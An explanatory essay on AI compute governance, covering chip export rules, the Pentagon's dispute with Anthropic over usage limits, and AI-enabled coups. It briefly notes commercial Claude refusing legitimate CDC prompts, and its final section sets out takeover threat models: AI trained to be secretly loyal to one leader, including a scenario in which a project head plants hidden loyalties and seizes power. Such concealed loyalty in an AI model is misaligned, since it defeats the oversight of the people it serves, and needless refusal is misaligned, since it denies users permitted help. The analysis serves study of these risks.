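The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American AI companies can use about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad (cited in ChinaTalk). The estimate measures access rather than ownership, and AI companies often use chips they don't own. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the chips it trains on. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that only a handful of firms and states can use the chip clusters used to train frontier models.

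The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in chips should, by itself, produce a lead of only about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The institute also estimates that Chinese companies recover half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

Distillation complicates the case that open models provide independence. If the estimate is right, many of the best free models got part of their ability from closed American ones, and their progress will slow if closed developers manage to hide more of what their models do. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

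### American companies that run Chinese models

Americans already use open-weight models heavily. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren.

The share of tokens overstates the share of spending. If all the open-weight models cost a thirtieth as much as the closed ones, 60% of the tokens would account for less than 5% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers also want to switch between models, so they probably use Chinese ones more than most AI users do. But the figure excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, and the House committees think router data could therefore greatly understate the total.

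The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service. In an April letter to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, the committees quoted his earlier description of Qwen as "fast and cheap". DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor software on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

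Anysphere took Moonshot's free K2.5 model, trained it further and sold the result as its own, and SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 at an implied price of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Moonshot can't withdraw Anysphere's copy of K2.5, but pressure from Anysphere's own government may lead the company to stop using it.

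### The House chairmen's report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two committees, published their findings on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The chairmen compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

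The chairmen make 12 recommendations, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from being spent on them. They also want an American open-weight programme that combines public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to leading American models for training.

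The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about hidden dangers. Uren calls the discussion of specific security risks "a bit handwavy", because the chairmen state that the risks are growing but that ordinary tests may not detect them. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain more. DoorDash treats whatever its models produce as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. Uren is more worried that American developers won't offer anything as good at the same price.

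The tenants' federation could still download Qwen under the proposed bans, but a software company that wants federal contracts might find it simplest to stop using Chinese models for all its federal work, and then for everything else. Without a competitive American open-weight model, which the committees say does not exist at present, many of these companies would go back to closed models. If the bans arrived before the American programme did, they would therefore make the closed developers more important as gatekeepers.

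### Why chips are easier to control than models

A government can't recall a model that people have copied, but it can stop a shipment of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation, based on four properties of computing power.

1. It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.
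2. It is excludable. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work isn't available for another's.
3. It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and know how fast each one is.
4. Few firms make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them.

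Unlike chips, released model weights fit on a few hard drives, and millions of people can use copies at the same time. American export policy now reflects this difference. The rule that tightened control of chips in November 2026 also removed an earlier control on certain model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The rule on renting chips abroad

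Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

1. An exporter wants to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States.
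2. The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the exporter must presume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt.
3. If the data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than a set amount of computing power, the exporter needs a licence.
4. BIS decides each application on its merits.

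The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it has about 15,832 units (1,979 × 8). The limit is therefore 758 H100s, or five racks of a newer Nvidia system, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

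This limit restricts training much more than it restricts running agents. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of 757 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier training run. Under the cost table's assumptions, the same chips could keep 47,000 agents running. Agents also don't need to share a building, so a company could in principle spread them over several unconnected data centres, each under the limit.

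Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

Its legal footing is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service wasn't subject to export rules, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of them. A data centre that relied on the old advice might challenge this new position in court.

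The rule also affects countries that are not suspected of building frontier models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore get these chips for a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university or cooperative can. This favours American ownership of the chips that Brazilians use to run their agents.

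### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

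That forecast describes the worst case. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, although the rule applies there too, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than do developers that combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, and Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether such systems can sustain a long training run.

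Zhipu's delays are weaker evidence about the rule, because its flagship GLM-5.5, planned for November, was already late when the rule took effect. One source partly blamed American defences against distillation. In the meantime Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times as large because of a new design. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for designs that get more from a smaller model.

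If Moonshot slows down, its competitors in San Francisco would benefit, as would governments that fear Chinese military use of AI. The losers would include people who download Kimi for free, some of them Americans. Anysphere could keep training its copy of K2.5, but a small group without Anysphere's engineers would have to wait for K4.

### Kaplan's figures

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make chips look less decisive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit the development of more powerful models. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According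 to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

Other figures that Kaplan published show that models can improve without better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text equally well after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The gains came from later training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. That stage also uses chips, and the total of 10²⁶ includes it, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

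The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Kaplan also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, produce training data and give models practice, and the total for one finished model includes none of this. Someone who knew Anthropic's methods could repeat a training run for far less than Anthropic spent discovering them.

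### What this means for control through chips

Laws that cover models based on training operations are the most exposed to gains in training efficiency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心, so a model can be among the best in the world and fall below it. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. If better algorithms cut the training needed for a given ability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress. The threefold rate is an assumption, but it is close to Nesov's guess at the gain from new methods in 2026.

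The same arithmetic limits how long export rules can keep a particular ability from a rival. If an ability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Starting at 10²⁶ with *g* = 3, the requirement after two years is about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A cluster of 757 H100s, which would have needed ten years at the original requirement, could then finish in about fourteen months without any licence. International agreements that rely on inspectors watching large data centres have the same weakness, which alarmed backslashN.

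Small developers may benefit less from new algorithms than large ones do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs grow. In a hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run that is 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Where this is true, the owners of the largest clusters gain the most from algorithmic progress, even though that progress was expected to make clusters matter less.

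Better algorithms also don't make chips less useful to their owners. If each agent needs half as much computing power, a landlord with a data centre and a tenant with one chip can each run twice as many agents, so the ratio between them stays the same. Control of chips is therefore becoming a poor way to stop someone from using a given model, but it remains an effective way to influence who can run the most agents, try the most experiments and train the next model first.

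### Publicly and commonly owned chips

Governments could own some of the chips and lend them to people who can't get access through the market. Garrido-Merchán's examples are the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC, a European programme of shared supercomputers. The task force that designed the American programme asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

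If JUPITER ran at 40% of its top speed and did nothing else, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. By Kaplan's figures, a public body in Europe may therefore already have enough chips to train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claude models. But it would lack Anthropic's methods, data and years of experiments, and it would have to turn away the climate scientists and physicists who share the machine.

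A public model has precedents on a smaller scale. In 2022 BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, trained the openly licensed language model BLOOM on 384 chips of a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and by the usual estimate its training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 1/250 of 10²⁶. The House chairmen's proposed programme would resemble BigScience, but with more money and a legal way to learn from closed models.

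Training one good open model would help small groups more than giving each of them a little time on a public machine, because they could all use copies of the model. But a public machine also has a gatekeeper, a committee that decides which projects may use it, and the government that funds the machine can change the committee or the budget. A tenants' federation in dispute with a public housing authority might hesitate to rely on the government that funds the authority for its agents as well.

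Garrido-Merchán therefore separates state ownership from a commons, in which the people who use a resource make its rules. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. Their rules typically set who belonged, tied what members took to what they contributed, and included monitoring and penalties that increased with repeated or serious offences. Chips need such rules more than model weights do, because any number of members can copy a model, but server time that one member uses is unavailable to the others.

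If 1,000 households in the federation each run one agent on the two rented servers in the table, each household pays about $35 a month for the servers and about $8 for half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. The same open-weight model from a commercial host would cost $13, so each household would pay $30 a month extra for control, and could save that money by leaving the effort to the others. The federation can easily prevent this free-riding because, unlike the benefits of a clean-air rule, an agent can be withheld from anyone who doesn't pay.

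## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

A developer that keeps its model closed can set conditions on its use, while one that releases the weights has little control over what people do with them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses", turned to other suppliers and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". One federal court has found the designation illegal, and another has upheld part of it.

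### How a usage policy works

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. Ordinary customers must accept Anthropic's standard policy to use Claude, so one document can forbid the same uses to all of them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three ways Anthropic limits the use of Claude.

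1. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests.
2. Monitoring software looks for harmful use of the commercial version and sometimes steps in.
3. Customers accept the usage policy as part of their contract.

The Pentagon used its own version of the model, Claude Gov, under its own policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but kept the two limits. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. Both limits were therefore "purely contractual", in Lin's words. If a military unit had broken them, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else, such as a journalist, and could then have sued or stopped supplying new models.

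Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't require anyone to monitor its use, because the model itself turns them down. But training can also block uses that nobody meant to block. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

These limits matter because mass surveillance used to need a great deal of labour. Suppose an agency wanted to spend ten minutes on the records of each of 330 million Americans. That comes to 55 million hours, or a year's work for 27,500 analysts, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. With AI agents the agency needs computing power and a model that complies, so part of the analysts' power to refuse passes to whoever trains the model and writes its contract. (A developer could also train AI personnel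 to be loyal to one leader.)

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with both limits in force. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

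Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contracts by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon became more suspicious of Anthropic after one of the company's executives asked a military software contractor about Claude's use in a January operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust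 the company.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

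Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have changed little about its current plans, and the dispute was mainly over who decides how it may use Claude later.

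### What a government can do about a refusal

The government used or threatened five measures, which differ a lot in what they would mean for other developers.

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on a developer with similar limits |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from someone else | Loses the contract | Can refuse if it can do without military sales |
| Require "any lawful use" in every contract | Can't win a new one on its own terms | Must choose between its limits and military sales |
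| Designate a supply chain risk | Defence contractors can't use Claude in their military work | Risks losing other customers too |
| Ban all dealings with defence contractors | Loses customers, and perhaps suppliers, that also serve the military | Risks its whole business |
| Compel supply | Must provide Claude without the limits | Can't refuse at any price |

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the stronger measures raise the cost of refusal. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, whereas Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times the agreement's average yearly value. A developer willing to give up $100 million on principle might still give in if it stood to lose $2 billion.

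The government could override a contract more easily than a model's training. An order could cancel a clause in a day, but someone would have to retrain a model that has learned to refuse. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether the act could force Anthropic to do that retraining.

Hegseth's two threats imply that Claude is both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin saw a contradiction, but Claude could be both, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more harm the supplier can do by refusing. That risk is a reason to keep a second supplier ready, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes army uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government later conceded that no law authorised the ban on all commercial dealings.

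### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
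| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin found little support for the designation. It rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon's own rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't, and the government dropped the claim. The government then argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might hide something in a future version of Claude. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it.

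The appeals court in Washington took a much broader view of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works, which the second law counts as a risk. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under the second law too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

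The disagreement about motive comes partly from the wording of the laws. On free speech, however, the courts reached opposite conclusions from largely the same facts. The opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) points out that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding and that the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential. In reply to a similar argument, Lin said that the two limits were just as old and that talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute had become public.

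The timing of the government's measures doesn't show whether they were a response to Anthropic's refusal or to its public statement, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The scope of the measures is more informative. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and keep it out of weapons, but not why a federal housing agency had to give Claude up as well. Trump's and Hegseth's posts also attacked Anthropic's politics and "rhetoric", which suggests that they wanted to punish the company too.

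The Washington ruling could affect every large AI developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions hinder it. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic calls this "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A secretary still needs reasonable grounds, but Steptoe notes that the court resolves ambiguities in the government's favour when national security is involved.

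### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the government-wide ban, the ban on commercial dealings and the first designation. The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

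On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

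Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with RedState's account of the case, in which Anthropic had permitted weapons development and ruled out only lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

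### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but citizens have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a danger even if it doesn't intend sabotage. In a declaration to Lin's court, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying during negotiations in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. During a missile attack, there might be no time for such a call. The government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that can forbid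 mass surveillance could later forbid something most voters support.

Anthropic replies that it never claimed a right to direct operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. On this view, a supplier that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the state free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic also has better evidence than most customers about how Claude fails, which is a good reason to listen to it about autonomous weapons but a weaker reason to listen to it about surveillance.

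For surveillance, the company's stronger argument is that "lawful" permits too much. American agencies can often buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Each purchase may be legal and reveal little, but AI can combine the data into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. Congress never had to decide whether to allow this for the whole population when it would have taken 27,500 analysts. The executive branch's own lawyers usually make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret.

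Critics of both sides say that neither a contract nor an executive order is democratic control. Amodei and Michael negotiated the limits in private emails, and the public could read most of them only because of the lawsuit. The people a surveillance programme would watch were not parties to the contract and couldn't have enforced it. Anthropic also chose whom to protect. Its limit covered mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners, and the company could change the policy without asking either group.

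A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and agency, and citizens could challenge violations in court if the law gave them that right. But legislatures are slow. Congress passed the law at issue in the Washington case in 2018, before companies sold models like Claude, and the judges had to decide what "manipulate" means for a model that learns to refuse. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises them for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

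### Whether rival suppliers made the refusal pointless

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that would never hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says it accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it strengthened the surveillance wording a few days later, after criticism. The weapons clause forbids independent use only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it adds little to the existing rules. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses, and Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April.

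OpenAI gave up some contractual control but said it kept more technical control. Its models would run in the cloud with its own safety software, and its staff would stay involved. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If the protections work, they could stop a use that Anthropic's contract could only prohibit. But the Washington court's reasoning could then also apply to OpenAI, because safety software that blocks a request changes how the product works, just as training does.

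When a supplier refuses a customer who can turn to a rival, the customer bears only the switching costs and any loss in quality. Suppose Claude is worth $300 million a year to the Pentagon, the next best model is worth $270 million a year, and switching costs $50 million. Anthropic's refusal would then cost the Pentagon $50 million once and $30 million a year. If every supplier refused, the Pentagon would lose the full $300 million a year.

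But a united refusal is unlikely without coordination. If five developers could each do the work and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each had a 50% chance, all five would refuse about 3% of the time. The developers also face a collective action problem, because a developer that refuses loses the business, and the forbidden use goes ahead anyway if a single rival accepts. An agreement among them to refuse together might also break competition law.

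AI developers' employees have more freedom to act together. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Developers compete hard for these employees, so a threat to resign could give them some influence. However, Google reportedly signed with the Pentagon despite the brief.

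The government's behaviour suggests that Claude was hard to replace at first. Hegseth allowed six months to replace it, and the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, other officials were discussing how to use Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic had withheld from general sale. Anthropic therefore had some bargaining power, but it didn't get the Pentagon to accept its terms.

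The dispute did not ruin Anthropic. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This does not show that other developers could refuse safely, because an injunction had been blocking the harshest measures since late March, and a smaller company might not have survived until a court acted.

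Even if every developer of closed models refused, a government could download an open-weight model and retrain it to comply. That model would probably be some months behind the best closed models, which matters less for sorting through personal records than for fighting an enemy with newer AI.

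## How few people would be needed to seize or hold power

AI agents could replace surveillance analysts who might have refused to do the work. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the same argument about soldiers, officials and engineers. Even dictators have always depended on other people, who could refuse to help. If AI could replace those people, a small group or a single person might be able to overthrow a government, including a democratic one.

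### How a coup works without AI

In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one at a time. Tom Davidson gives Venezuela as an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups in mature democracies are extremely rare.

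A small part of an army can seize power. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, each unit assumes that the others have accepted it. A tenth of the army could win this way even if most of the rest disliked the new leader.

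The plotters still have to recruit that tenth without anyone giving them away. If each recruit independently has a 1% chance of warning the government, the chance that none of *n* recruits does is 0.99ⁿ.

| People who must cooperate | Chance that nobody warns the government |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real recruits influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the number of people a plot needs matters. If AI reduced that number from 1,000 to 10, keeping the plot secret would go from almost impossible to likely.

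Holding power takes far more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually returned power to a more democratic government because many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate.

### Three ways AI could replace supporters

In April 2025, the research institute Forethought wrote about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within 5 or 10 years. It also described three risk factors.

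1. **AI that is loyal to one leader.** A leader has to keep winning the support of soldiers and officials, who may refuse an illegal order. A developer could train their AI replacements to obey. Nobody has to be planning a coup at that point. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI that follows orders, and in a crisis there may be no time to settle what it should do when an order breaks the law.
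2. **Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack military systems or find gaps in a constitution, while their opponents had to make do with weaker tools.

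One of the report's invented scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges the country's AI development into a single project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he makes every future system secretly loyal to him, and no outside body has AI good enough to detect this. The military then installs these systems in its drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

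Reeves succeeds only because several protections are already gone. His project has no rival, hardly any human researchers are left to object, and the military gets its AI from one source. The scenario is still useful because each of these changes has an ordinary justification, such as national security or efficiency, and Reeves starts out trying to prevent an abuse of power.

### Keeping any one person from commanding enough force

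Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. Outside auditors would check for such loyalties, and several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful capabilities so that each could check the others. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers. A more speculative proposal would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, so that putting down an uprising would fall to human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

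Buying an army's robots from several suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots and all of one supplier's robots join a coup, the plotters have a third of the force, and Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough. The other robots would have to resist to stop them. In the interview, Davidson points out that if 90% of the systems are designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% loyal to the plotters can win. A seemingly cautious rule that robots do nothing when in doubt would therefore help the plotters, but robots that chose a side by themselves would be frightening too.

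Joint approval looks more promising. Suppose a large robot force moves only if at least three of five officials agree, and each official has a 10% chance of joining a coup. If they decide independently, three or more will join less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% if one official commands the force alone. The rule doesn't have to slow a real defence much. If each official can be reached in an emergency 80% of the time, at least three are available about 94% of the time. But the coup estimate depends on independent decisions, and five officials appointed by the same president may all make the same choice.

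Foreign governments also have a reason to want a country to keep its human soldiers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control over their weapons, and raises the question of whether military AI can allow for the kind of disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

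### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually, without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The need for citizens' labour is easy to overlook because every modern state has had it. As AI takes over the work, governments have less reason to serve their citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and competing states face the same choice.

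In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Suppose an economy with that wage share produces $1,000 billion a year, and the government taxes all income at 30%. If AI then doubles production while the share of wages falls to 10%, total tax revenue rises from $300 billion to $600 billion, but the part that comes from wages falls from $180 billion to $60 billion.

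| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total tax revenue | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Revenue from wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

The government is twice as rich but has much less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. AI could also make protest less effective by helping the police predict and break up unrest. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

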